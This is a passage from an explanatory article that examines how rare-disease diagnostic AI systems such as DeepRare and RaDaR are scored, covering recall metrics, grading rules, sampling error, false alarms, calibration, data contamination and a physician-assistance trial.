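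DeepRare's developers used a language model, GPT-4o, to compare the five suggestions with the reference diagnosis and report where that diagnosis appeared among them. GPT-4o was also one of the systems being tested, so it scored its own suggestions, which is awkward even though it did not rank first.

Reese and colleagues wanted to keep human and machine judgement out of the scoring as far as possible. Their software matched each suggested name to an entry in Mondo, a catalogue that reconciles other disease catalogues. It looked first for an identical name or synonym, then for the nearest entry above a similarity threshold. A suggestion counted as correct if it was the reference disease or a close parent of it, so "geleophysic dysplasia" was correct when the reference was "geleophysic dysplasia 2". They reasoned that no program could tell such subtypes apart without genetic data, which none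 of them received. Between 4% and 6% of the suggested names had no match in Mondo, so they could not count as correct.

For RareArena, Chen and colleagues graded answers with GPT-4o and gave credit for a parent term only if it had fewer than ten daughter disorders in Orphanet's classification. "3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency" was acceptable for the long-chain form of that deficiency, but "metabolic disease with cataract" was not. An answer more specific than the reference scored zero. For records from their four hospitals, they accepted only the reference diagnosis or a synonym.

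The name of the disease family on Lena's list would probably count as a hit under Reese and colleagues' rule. It would count under the RareArena rule only if the family were small, and it would be a miss under the hospital rule.

The choice of scoring rule can change a score substantially even when the system's answers stay the same. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) tested CaBot, an agentic system running on GPT-5.4, on letters from doctors referring 72 patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people who remain undiagnosed after extensive tests. CaBot named the correct broad category of disease in 50 cases (69.4%), named the specific disease or gene in 46 (63.9%), and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35 (48.6%). The abstract gives the 69.4% figure.

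The reference diagnoses were also of two kinds. Only 26 of the 72 patients were diagnosed through the network's evaluation, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 13 of them (50.0%). For the other 46, the researchers used the diagnosis the network's experts suggested after reviewing the records, and CaBot named it in 33 (71.7%). Agreeing with experts who have read the patient's history is presumably easier than predicting what a full evaluation will find.

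CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 8 of the 26 letters (30.8%) that had not already mentioned the diagnosis and, by subtraction, for 38 of the 46 (83%) that had. The 30.8% figure better indicates what CaBot adds when the referring doctor has not thought of the disease.

### How grading errors change a score

Researchers check a grader by comparing its verdicts with clinicians' verdicts, often using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For RareArena, GPT-4o's kappa with two clinicians was 0.95 and 0.97 when it judged only the first suggestion, and 0.83 and 0.87 when it judged five. The clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.89. These figures come from RareArena's original rule for parent terms, which Chen and colleagues later tightened, so they don't fully validate the grading behind RaDaR's scores.

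Human graders are not a perfect standard either. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores for 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Those cases come from general medicine, and the figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

The effect of grading errors can be worked out. Let *R* be the true recall, *m* the share of true hits that the grader misses, and *f* the share of true misses that it wrongly credits. Then:

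Observed recall = *R*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *R*)*f*

If a system's true recall is 60%, and the grader rejects 10% of the hits and credits 5% of the misses, the observed recall is 54% + 2% = 56%. With the same grader, a system with a true recall of 30% would score 27% + 3.5% = 30.5%. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 25.5, but the better system stays ahead.

Grading errors are worse when they affect systems unevenly. For example, two systems might each have a true recall of 50%, and the grader might overlook 10% of the hits from each. One system returns precise catalogue names, and the grader wrongly credits 5% of its misses. The other returns vaguer names, which are easier to read generously, and the grader wrongly credits 15% of its misses. The observed scores are then 47.5% and 52.5%, and the five-point difference comes entirely from the grading.

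False credit also becomes more likely as *k* grows, because the grader has another chance to make a mistake with each wrong name. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of wrong names, and its mistakes are independent, it will credit 9.6% of the cases in which all five names are wrong (1 − 0.98⁵). This may partly explain why GPT-4o agreed less well with clinicians on five names than on one.

### Scores from different studies

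Most of the published scores differ from one another in at least two of the conditions that matter.

| Study | Cases | Input | *k* | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues (2025) | 5,213 from published reports | HPO terms | 1 | Exomiser 35.5%, o1-preview 23.6% |
| Reese and colleagues (2025) | The same 5,213 | HPO terms | 3 | Exomiser 46.3%, o1-preview 31.2% |
| Reese and colleagues (2025) | The same 5,213 | HPO terms | 10 | Exomiser 58.5%, o1-preview 36.8% |
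| DeepRare (February 2026) | Seven public collections, 5,426 in all | HPO terms | 1 | DeepRare 57.18%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33.39% |
| DeepRare (February 2026) | 168 from Xinhua | HPO terms and exome | 1 | DeepRare 69.1%, Exomiser 55.9% |
| DeepRare (February 2026) | 162 from a children's hospital in Hunan | HPO terms and exome | 1 | DeepRare 63.6%, Exomiser 58.0% |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Reese and colleagues' cases | HPO terms | 5 | RaDaR 48.17% |
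| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 211 from Peking Union | Full admission record | 5 | RaDaR 66.92% |

Reese and colleagues tested seven language models, and OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, did best. Three were specialised medical models, and the best of those, Meditron3-70B, ranked the correct disease first in 19% of cases. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the models or adapt them to rare diseases. Their study is good evidence that Exomiser, a mature phenotype-matching program, beat unaided language models of that period, but the comparison is now dated. The researchers also had an interest in the result, because several of them belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser.

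DeepRare's comparison is also dated. The system led "the next best method", Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, by 23.79 points, but Anthropic released that model in February 2025, a year before the paper came out.

The 57.18% is an average "across all benchmarks", excluding Xinhua, and the developers do not state in the main text how they weighted it. The weighting matters because the collections differ greatly in size and difficulty. DeepRare's Recall@1 was 78% on 40 cases from the research literature, 74% on the 146 cases of MyGene2, a site where families and clinicians share genetic cases, and 29% on MIMIC-IV-Rare, a collection of 1,875 hospital discharge summaries from Boston. The average across these three collections is 60% if each collection counts equally, but 33% if each patient does.

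The best guide to what a hospital can expect is the result on the collection most like its own patients. The 40 literature cases are typical and well documented, because authors choose such cases to publish. Discharge summaries contain complications, old complaints and gaps, as most real records do. The mix of specialties also matters, because DeepRare's Recall@1 was 66% for diseases of the kidneys and urinary system but 31% for those of the lungs and breathing. The overall average is therefore of little use to a chest clinic.

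The *Nature* version of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* reports 2,919 diseases, but the preprint gives 3,134 in most places. The preprint also gives two totals for cases, 6,401 and 6,563, which differ by the 162 patients from Hunan. With the *Nature* disease count, the study averages only about two cases per disease.

Many researchers have tested Exomiser, and much the same program ranked the right answer first in anywhere from 6% to 83% of cases, depending on the patients, the input and the definition of a right answer. It scored 5.7% when Yang and colleagues gave it terms that software had extracted from Chinese hospital records, and 35.5% on the published cases that Reese and colleagues assembled. With exome data as well, it reached 55.9% and 58.0% in the two hospitals that supplied DeepRare's genetic cases. Reese and colleagues also cite a test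 on 4,877 patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme, in which Exomiser put the correct gene first 82.6% of the time. That figure counts correct genes rather than correct diseases, and all those patients already had a molecular diagnosis.

### RaDaR and Exomiser on the same cases

Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR had the highest Recall@5 of any system they ran on Reese and colleagues' cases, at 48.17%, and that it beat the phenotype-based tools, including Exomiser. This is hard to reconcile with the original study. In Reese and colleagues' own run, Exomiser's recall was 46.3% at rank 3 and 58.5% at rank 10. Recall cannot fall as *k* grows, so its Recall@5 must lie between those figures. Equal gains at each rank would put it just under 50%, and gains usually shrink further down a list, which would make it higher. RaDaR would probably have come second to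 Exomiser as Reese and colleagues ran and graded it.

Chen and colleagues did their own run of Exomiser, also without genetic data, and RaDaR outperformed it. The grading may explain much of the discrepancy. Exomiser returns precise subtypes, such as "Bardet-Biedl syndrome-14", and Reese and colleagues treated all the genetic forms of that syndrome as equivalent when they ranked the answers. Under a rule like the one for RareArena, a neighbouring subtype gets no credit because it is neither a synonym nor a parent of the reference diagnosis, while a language model that writes only "Bardet-Biedl syndrome" can still get credit. If Chen and colleagues applied such a rule here, it would have lowered Exomiser's score more than RaDaR's.

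Other differences, such as the version of Exomiser or of its disease data, could also have contributed. Even the number of cases is uncertain, because the RaDaR paper gives 5,213 in its text and 5,627 in a table. Running both systems' lists through both graders could settle the question with very little new computing.

The ranking of the systems can also change with *k*. On RareBench, the public collection of phenotype cases, RaDaR's Recall@5 was 53.93%, higher than every traditional tool's. But Chen and colleagues note that LIRICAL, a program that weighs each finding by how much more likely it makes a disease, had the highest Recall@1 of all systems, including the language models. On that evidence, a physician who looks only at the first diagnosis listed would prefer LIRICAL.

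### Sampling error

A score from one set of patients is an estimate, and another set of similar patients would give a somewhat different score. For an observed recall *p* on *N* independent cases, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

DeepRare's 78% score on 40 cases is much less certain than its 29% score on 1,875 cases. The confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90% for the first and from 27% to 31% for the second.

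Chen and colleagues report RaDaR's recall at Peking Union as 66.92% ± 0.35. They ran each case set ten times, and the 0.35 is the standard error across those runs, which reflects how much RaDaR's answers vary when it rereads the same 211 records. It doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 211 patients, which is far larger, about 6 percentage points either way. This matters when comparing RaDaR with DeepSeek-R1 (61.80%) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (62.13%), because both scores fall inside that wider interval.

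The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Reese and colleagues' 5,213 cases cover only 378 diseases and come from 726 publications, so many of the patients closely resemble one another. Treating them as independent gives Exomiser's 35.5% a margin of 1.3 points. At the other extreme, if a program recognised either every patient with a given disease or none of them, the set would amount to only 378 independent cases and the margin would be nearly 5 points. The true margin is presumably in between. Exomiser's 12-point lead over o1-preview looks safe with either margin, but a lead of two or three points on such a set would not.

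Breaking a score down by disease makes the problem worse. Among diseases with ten or fewer test cases, DeepRare's developers found that it had a Recall@1 above 80% for 31.8%, against 26.6% for DeepSeek-R1. For a disease with five or fewer cases, a recall above 80% means getting every case right, which a mediocre system can do by luck when there are only one or two. The comparison between the two systems is still informative because luck can help both in the same way, but the 31.8% doesn't show what share of these diseases DeepRare recognises reliably.

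### DeepRare against five physicians

In the DeepRare paper, the system outperformed five physicians, each with at least ten years of practice in rare diseases, at diagnosing cases from Xinhua Hospital. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but no AI tools. On average, they named the reference diagnosis first in 54.6% of cases, compared with 64.4% for DeepRare. They listed it among up to five diagnoses in 65.6% of cases, compared with 78.5% for DeepRare.

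The comparison covers 163 of an initial 200 cases. The developers excluded the other 37 because physicians judged that the outpatient notes contained too little information. It is reasonable not to ask people to diagnose from almost no information, but such notes are common in practice, and the result applies only to patients whose notes physicians found adequate. DeepRare's Recall@1 on all 200 cases would have been between 52.5%, if it had got all 37 wrong, and 71%, if it had got them all right. The physicians' average would have changed too, so the effect on the gap between them and DeepRare is unknown.

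DeepRare and the physicians both received only the HPO terms that software had extracted from the notes. The inputs were equal, but they suited DeepRare, which is built to search on such terms, better than they suited physicians, who normally examine the patient, ask questions, and read the history in order. RaDaR's recall fell by 28 to 44 points when it was given only the terms. Nobody has measured the equivalent loss for these physicians, but it could easily exceed the ten points by which they trailed DeepRare.

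The five-name comparison is also flawed because the physicians could list fewer than five diseases when they were highly confident, while DeepRare always aimed for five. A physician who listed only two had fewer chances to be right. Comparing only the first disease on each list avoids this problem, so 64.4% and 54.6% are the fairer figures to compare.

DeepRare's 64.4% corresponds to 105 of 163 cases. Its 95% interval is 0.644 ± 1.96 × √(0.644 × 0.356/163), or about 57% to 72%. The physicians' 54.6% falls just below that range, but this is not enough to establish a difference, because the interval leaves out the sampling error in the physicians' average. More importantly, it ignores that both sides diagnosed the same patients. A paired analysis accounts for this by using only the cases on which they disagreed, since cases that both got right or both got wrong don't show which side is better.

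An average of 54.6% is equivalent to 89 correct cases for a typical physician, 16 fewer than DeepRare. Very different patterns of disagreement could produce that gap:

| | Only DeepRare right | Only the physician right | Both right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 30 | 14 | 75 | 44 |
| Many disagreements | 60 | 44 | 45 | 14 |

If the two are equally good, McNemar's paired test shows that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time in the first pattern and about 14% of the time in the second. Most researchers would not call the difference established in the second. The main text reports the averages without a paired test or an interval, so readers cannot tell which pattern is closer to the truth. The distinction also matters in practice, because in the second pattern the physician is right in 44 cases where DeepRare is wrong, and a hospital that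 let the system overrule its physicians would lose those diagnoses.

The five physicians also may not represent their profession well, since one unusually good or poor diagnostician shifts an average of five considerably. A full analysis would treat the physicians, like the patients, as a sample.

The preprint describes DeepRare as the first computational model to surpass human experts in diagnosing rare diseases, but an earlier paper made a similar claim for PhenoBrain, one of the tools DeepRare uses. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* (2025) reports that PhenoBrain surpassed 50 specialist physicians on 75 cases, with the reference diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 61.3%. That study had ten times as many physicians as the DeepRare study but fewer than half as many cases, and PhenoBrain's interval runs from about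 50% to 72%. When the researchers combined PhenoBrain's predictions with those of the specialists, top-3 recall rose to 76.8%. To produce a gain of that size, the specialists must have recognised many diseases that PhenoBrain had not, much as in the second row of the table.

### Comparing systems under identical conditions

Recall@k is most useful when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. DeepRare's developers did this when they compared language models working alone with the same models inside DeepRare. Across five public collections, GPT-4o's average Recall@1 rose from 26.11% to 54.67%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 26.99% to 56.94%. The cases, the grader and the underlying model were the same in each pair, so the gain must come from the steps that DeepRare adds. The gain is also far too large to be sampling error, and the other models the developers tested improved too.

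The result still measures retrieval of known answers from solved cases. Part of the gain comes from the case bank, which draws on some of the same collections as the tests. The developers removed identical matches between the two, but another patient with the same disease from the same source could remain. One of the collections, a set of metabolic cases called RAMEDIS, has 624 patients but only 74 diseases, an average of more than eight patients per disease. That may be why the case search helped so much there and not at all with the German outpatients. The search should help less when a child's disease has no close precedent in the bank.

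The comparison with Exomiser is less secure, even though both programs received the same terms and exomes. DeepRare led by 22 of 168 patients at Xinhua and by nine of 162 at Hunan. The paper calls the advantage significant, but how strong the evidence from nine patients is depends on how often the two programs disagreed. Because DeepRare uses Exomiser's output, they may have disagreed rarely, which would make a lead of nine stronger evidence. The number of cases that each program alone got right would settle this, and the developers must already have it.

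A hospital choosing between the two could produce that count from its own solved cases. It would run both programs on the same records, including those that convert badly to HPO terms, and fix the value of *k* and the rule for matching names before anyone saw the lists. The graders would not know which program had suggested which disease. At the 5 to 10 minutes per case that Chen and colleagues report for DeepRare, 200 cases would take 17 to 33 hours of computing, and the specialists' grading time would probably cost more.

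## What a high Recall@k leaves unknown

A hospital that ran two programs on 200 solved cases would learn how often each one ranks the right disease near the top when the patient has a rare disease. Every patient in RaDaR's tests had one. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, included patients from their four hospitals only if they had a confirmed rare-disease diagnosis, and DeepRare's developers likewise removed the 28,150 Xinhua patients who had none. Tests of this kind can count missed diseases but not false alarms, because they include no patients without a rare disease.

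### False alarms depend on who is tested

Suppose a screening program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 90% of the patients with a rare disease and 10% of those without. A physician who sees a flag wants to know something else, namely how many flagged patients are truly ill. This share is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the prevalence *p*, the share of all tested patients who have a rare disease:

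Positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

For 1,000 patients, the same program gives these results:

| Patients with a rare disease | Correct flags | False alarms | Flagged patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 6% | 54 | 94 | 36% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The first row resembles a research dataset. The second is close to the upper estimate of how many people live with a rare disease, and the third might describe a general clinic where most such patients already have a diagnosis.

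*RareLens*, by a different Chen and colleagues, did include patients without rare diseases. Its benchmark has 157,525 cases, of which 27% are rare. On a separate test set, its screening model, RareAlert, had a sensitivity of 77.8%, a specificity of 93.5% and a positive predictive value of 81.8%. But RareAlert is meant for every patient at a first visit, and the paper puts the prevalence of rare diseases in the population at 3.5 to 5.9%. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be only 30 to 43%. At the upper prevalence, 1,000 first visits would produce 46 correct flags and 61 false alarms, and RareAlert would miss 13 patients. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look at the record, but probably not if it leads straight to exome sequencing.

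Even these figures hold only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new setting. The benchmark's cases come from published reports and hospital records, and a family doctor's note from a first visit may contain much less detail.

Without its optional classifier, DeepRare would return five false suggestions for a patient with no rare disease, such as a child with an ordinary viral illness. Sharjah24's *China unveils AI system DeepRare for rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 professionals at over 600 institutions have used DeepRare's online platform since July 2025. The system's published recall would apply to their use only if the cases they entered resembled those in the tests.

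### iGenRARE and the program that always answers "no"

Researchers at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi have built iGenRARE, an agentic system that screens records for signs of a rare disease, then ranks possible diagnoses and recommends tests. Aamna Al Shehhi, who leads the project, told The National that the team had tested it on US records from 20,238 patients, 5,067 of whom had rare diseases. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it correctly classified as having or not having a rare disease, was 68% using the first hospital visit, 88% using the first two visits and 91% using the whole history.

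About 75% of those patients had no rare disease, so a program that always answered "no" would be 75% accurate without finding anyone who had one. If the researchers computed accuracy on this mix, iGenRARE's 68% at the first visit was worse than that. If the test had equal numbers of patients with and without rare diseases, always answering "no" would score only 50%, and 68% would be an improvement. The newspaper article doesn't state the mix and cites no paper that would.

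Even if the 68% score covers the full mix of patients, iGenRARE could still be useful. A system that caught 90% of the rare-disease patients and correctly cleared 61% of the others would score 68%, and a clinic might well want it as a first filter. Conversely, a system could score 91% on this mix by clearing every patient without a rare disease, yet miss 36% of those with one. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each visit would show how often the system makes each kind of error.

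The result for the whole history also depends on where the researchers cut off the records, since late entries can reflect suspicions the doctors already had.

### Confidence, and the option to give no answer

Recall@k does not reflect how confident the system is. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system makes 100 suggestions with 90% confidence, about 90 are correct. The two invented systems below both have a Recall@1 of 60% on 100 cases.

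| System | Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

A physician cannot tell A's good suggestions from its bad ones. With B, the physician can rely more on the confident half of its suggestions and treat the rest as guesses.

B could also withhold its answer whenever its confidence is below 50%. It would then answer 50 cases, 45 of them correctly, and could recommend referral to a specialist centre for the other 50. The physician would see 5 wrong answers instead of 40, but B's Recall@1 would fall from 60% to 45% because the measure counts a withheld answer as a miss. A developer who tunes a system for recall therefore has no reason to let it withhold answers. Reporting both the share of cases answered (50%) and the share of those answers that are correct (90%) would be fairer.

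A system that is well calibrated on patients with confirmed rare diseases may be overconfident in a clinic. Suppose that when it gives a disease a probability of 80%, it is right 80% of the time among patients who all have a rare disease. If only half of a clinic's patients have one, and the system is just as confident about the other half, its 80% suggestions will be right 40% of the time.

One correct diagnosis doesn't show whether a system's probabilities are well calibrated. An Arabic article, 24.ae's *AI Solves the Riddles of Rare Diseases* (2026), describes a 77-year-old at the Mayo Clinic whose doctors suspected heart failure. A program that reads heart tracings gave a 98% probability of cardiac amyloidosis, a rare disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, and further tests confirmed it. Checking the 98% figure would require knowing what share of the other patients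 with scores that high also had the disease.

Scores from different language models are not interchangeable. When the *RareLens* researchers asked several models to rate the same patients' risk of a rare disease, the two models that disagreed most differed by 26 points on average. A clinic would have to check each model's scores against outcomes before treating them as probabilities. Chen and colleagues measured physicians' calibration in RaDaR's trial and found that assisted physicians were more often overconfident, but they do not report RaDaR's own calibration.

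### Weighting a miss by its harm

Recall@k also counts every miss equally. A newborn with high blood ammonia can suffer brain damage within days if doctors do not treat the cause. A child like Lena may have a disease with no specific treatment. Her diagnosis still matters because it ends the search and informs her parents' decisions about another pregnancy, but a month's delay does less harm.

Suppose two systems are tested on 100 patients. Ten have a disease that needs urgent treatment, and 90 have one with no specific treatment.

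| | Urgent diseases found | Other diseases found | Recall@5 | Harm-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 2 of 10 | 68 of 90 | 70% | 46% |
| System D | 9 of 10 | 57 of 90 | 66% | 77% |

System C has the better recall, although it misses eight of the ten patients for whom speed matters most. The last column gives each case a weight, *w*, according to the harm of missing it:

Harm-weighted recall = (sum of *w* over cases found) / (sum of *w* over all cases)

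Here an urgent disease has a weight of 10 and any other disease a weight of 1. System D therefore scores (9 × 10 + 57)/(10 × 10 + 90), or 77%.

The weight of 10 is arbitrary, but the exact number often doesn't change the ranking. In this example, D scores higher whenever missing an urgent disease is considered more than about 1.6 times as bad as missing a non-urgent one, and few clinicians would put the ratio lower. Developers could publish results for a range of weights, and clinicians and families should help set that range before anyone sees the scores. A complete measure would also subtract points for wrong suggestions, and subtract more for one that leads to a biopsy than for one that a blood test can rule out.

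Published measures only partly reflect how much different errors matter. *RareLens*, by Chen and colleagues, reports an F2 score of 0.785 for RareAlert. F2 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and gives sensitivity more weight, so a missed patient lowers the score more than a false alarm does. However, it gives every rare disease the same weight.

The study's threshold for a flag also rests on an unstated assumption about harm. The threshold maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which minimises total harm only if one miss is as harmful as (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms, where *p* is the fraction of patients with a rare disease. That ratio is 2.7 for the study's dataset and about 16 at a prevalence of 5.9%. Both numbers come from prevalence alone, so a clinic would have to decide for itself whether either is a reasonable weighting of misses against false alarms.

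RaDaR's developers break its results down by how common the disease is, its specialty, whether its cause is genetic and whether the disease affects several organ systems. Adding a row for treatable diseases would take little work. The *RareLens* team has compiled treatment information on 1,021 rare diseases, which could serve as a first list, though specialists would still have to mark the urgent ones.

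### Test cases the model may have read

Language models' training data can include medical journals. A model tested on a published case report may therefore have been trained on both the patient's history and the diagnosis, and its score would then partly measure memorization.

RaDaR's developers kept their test cases out of its specialised training, and for any disease with three or fewer published cases, they held out every case. But they started from a model that others had already trained on public text, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that this text included the test cases. They tried to reduce the risk by rephrasing the case histories, which makes word-for-word recall less likely, but a model may still recognise a patient from an unusual combination of age, findings and course of illness.

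A stronger remedy is a time split, in which researchers test the model only on cases first published after its training data ended. They need fresh cases for every new model. If the system searches the web, as DeepRare does, they also have to block pages published after that date, or it may find the case report. A time split doesn't make the cases more typical, since authors still choose and tidy the ones they publish.

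Unpublished hospital records address both problems. Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on such records from 334 patients, and its Recall@5 ranged from 48% at KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore to 84% at Xijing. These results are probably the best evidence that RaDaR does more than reproduce memorized cases. But teaching hospitals publish reports on their most unusual patients, and the Singapore records date from 2015 to 2020, so some of those cases may have been published since. A hospital that builds its own test set should search for its published case reports and remove the patients they describe.

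Hospital notes in shared research databases are a less certain safeguard. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) and the *RareLens* benchmark both use records from MIMIC-IV, a Boston database available to researchers worldwide.

A lower score on unpublished patients doesn't prove that a model had memorised the published ones, because the unpublished patients may also be harder to diagnose. In a study of Undiagnosed Diseases Network patients by Cathy Shyr and colleagues, reported by Vanderbilt University Medical Center, two language models reached diagnostic rates of 13.3% and 10.0%, compared with 5.6% for earlier clinical review. These rates are low compared with most published recall scores, but many doctors had already failed to diagnose these patients. To isolate the effect of memorisation, researchers could compare one model's recall on cases published shortly before and after its training data ended, matched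 by disease and journal.

### RaDaR's visit-by-visit study

In most tests, a system gets one record per patient and has to name the disease. Chen and colleagues also tested whether RaDaR could have named it sooner than the doctors did. They studied 113 patients from Peking Union and Xuanwu hospitals whose rare disease nobody had suspected at the first visit. They reconstructed each patient's record as it stood after every visit, stopping just before doctors first documented suspecting the final diagnosis. RaDaR then listed up to ten diseases for each version of the record.

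Reviewers dated suspicion of a disease from the first mention of it or the first test specific to it. For example, an antibody test for *Bartonella henselae* counted as suspicion of cat-scratch disease, but genome sequencing did not count because it isn't aimed at any one disease.

RaDaR named the final diagnosis before the documented suspicion in 69 patients (61.06%) and at the same visit in 29 (25.66%). It did neither in the other 15. The mean potential lead was 1.62 visits, or 1.87 months, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 3.21 months.

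One of these patients had lived with fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and exome sequencing of the blood had found nothing. At the first visit, RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum, which is caused by a variant that may be present only in the affected tissue. Doctors considered the disease at the fourth visit, and genetic testing of a tissue sample later supported the diagnosis. A doctor who followed up RaDaR's suggestion at the first visit could have ordered that test months earlier.

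Only 13 of the 113 patients had a lead of more than three months, and five of those had more than ten. If the mean of 1.87 months covers all 113 patients, those five account for more than a fifth of the total lead time, so the typical lead was probably shorter than the mean.

The abstract also describes the lead as 50.18% of the interval between a patient's first visit to the hospital and the suspicion. That figure averages each patient's own percentage, so a patient who waited two weeks counts as much as one who waited two years. The 1.87-month lead is about a third of the mean interval of 5.78 months. It is only 4% of the mean 46 months from first symptom to suspicion, most of which passed before the patients reached these hospitals. The researchers argue that RaDaR might save more time if doctors used it earlier, but earlier records would also contain less information.

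The scoring favored RaDaR. The first list that included the disease counted even if later lists omitted it, and so did a list that only "strongly implied" the diagnosis. More visits gave RaDaR more chances to succeed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the main results use all ten names or only the first five. Doctors may have considered some diseases without writing them down, which would make RaDaR's lead look longer than it was.

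The comparison between models is more secure, because all of them read the same records under the same rules. For each patient, the researchers computed:

Score = 1 − *V*(model) / (*V*(all) + 1)

*V*(model) is the first visit at which the model named the disease, and *V*(all) is the patient's number of visits. For a patient with four visits, a model scores 0.8 if it names the disease at the first visit and 0.2 if it first does so at the fourth. RaDaR averaged 0.47, against 0.41 for gpt-oss and 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1. Specialised training seems to have helped, but gpt-oss, a general model, scored only 0.06 lower.

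The study cannot show that RaDaR would have shortened anyone's search for a diagnosis, because nobody acted on its lists. With ten suggestions per visit, RaDaR could have made up to 5,450 suggestions over the 545 visits, many of them repeats, and the wrong ones had no effect on care. In a clinic, a doctor who pursued the wrong suggestions first might reach the diagnosis later than without RaDaR.

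Acting on the lists would also have changed the records that RaDaR read next, because doctors had ordered tests based on their own ideas, and different ideas would have led to different tests. Each new imaging or procedure result increased RaDaR's odds of moving from a wrong list to a right one by about 15%. All 113 patients eventually received a confirmed rare-disease diagnosis, so the study contains no false alarms and no patients whose disease remains unknown.

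### From old records to patient outcomes

Filling these gaps takes several kinds of study. The table shows how much progress language models for rare diseases appear to have made by October 2026.

| Stage | What it adds | Furthest known example |
|---|---|---|
| External records | Whether recall holds up at other hospitals | Completed for DeepRare and RaDaR |
| Silent trial | False alarms and technical failures among current patients | Planned for iGenRARE |
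| Prospective comparison | Whether doctors with the system diagnose their own patients better or sooner than doctors without it | None known; RaDaR's trial used past cases |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients get better treatment and come to less harm | None known |

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but its output stays hidden from those giving care. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies a lack of local evidence on medical AI's performance, fairness and safety, and presents the silent trial as a way to obtain it. Al Shehhi described iGenRARE's planned trial as "the doctor using it in parallel with their practice". If the doctors can see its output, the trial isn't silent, and the suggestions may influence the diagnoses that researchers later use to score the system.

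Silent trials are harder to run for rare diseases than for common ones. Researchers need roughly 100 patients with a rare disease to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 percentage points. In a clinic where 1% of patients have one, they would need about 10,000 patients' records to find that many.

The trial must also establish which patients were truly ill. If the system correctly flags a child whom no doctor thinks of testing, the child never gets a diagnosis and the flag looks like a false alarm. An expert panel could review all the flagged patients and a random sample of the others, and follow them for a year or two. The trial also needs a rule for revealing a suggestion immediately when a child may have an urgent, treatable disease.

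*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included 75 of the 891 articles it identified from 2015 to 2025 and found no formal guidelines for conducting silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that researchers differed greatly in how they measured a tool's effectiveness.

Other stages have reporting guidelines, which list what researchers should disclose. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care, STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. Not all researchers have adopted them. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, which compared four models on one common and one rare disease, used the older STARD checklist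 from 2015. Following a guideline helps readers see, for instance, that every patient in a test had a rare disease, but it doesn't make the study's design sound.

RaDaR's developers point out that a randomised trial in routine care could take years, because diagnosis is slow and eligible patients are few. Reanalysis may be the quickest place to start, since the patients are already known and their genetic data are on file. According to 24.ae, doctors in the Boston study reviewed the model's hypotheses and ordered further tests before they confirmed the 18 diagnoses. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell how many of them an ordinary reanalysis would have found. To find out, a hospital could assign unsolved cases at random to reanalysis with or without a language model, give both groups the same expert hours, and count confirmed diagnoses and unnecessary tests after a year.

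## How physicians' judgement changes when they see the model's answer

RaDaR's developers also tested whether it helps physicians diagnose rare diseases better. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues used social media to recruit 84 physicians working in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology at 28 hospitals. They randomly assigned half to search the internet without any language model, and the other half to use both the internet and RaDaR.

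Each physician read five case histories of Peking Union patients who had a confirmed rare disease. Each history stopped before the diagnosis or any decisive test. The physicians first gave a diagnosis from memory, then reconsidered it with the tools they had and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group each physician was in.

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
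|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Accuracy from memory | 11.50% | 13.33% |
| Accuracy with tools | 28.00% | 49.44% |
| Minutes per case | 3.69 | 3.82 |
| Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Share of wrong answers with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

With the tools, the RaDaR group was 21.44 points more accurate (95% interval 11.20 to 31.68) and took about as long. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can help doctors diagnose rare diseases. The paper is a preprint, and the physicians read finished case histories instead of examining patients. They had a median of four years' experience, so specialists might gain less. The researchers found no sign that the benefit varied with experience, but 76 physicians are too few to rule out a difference.

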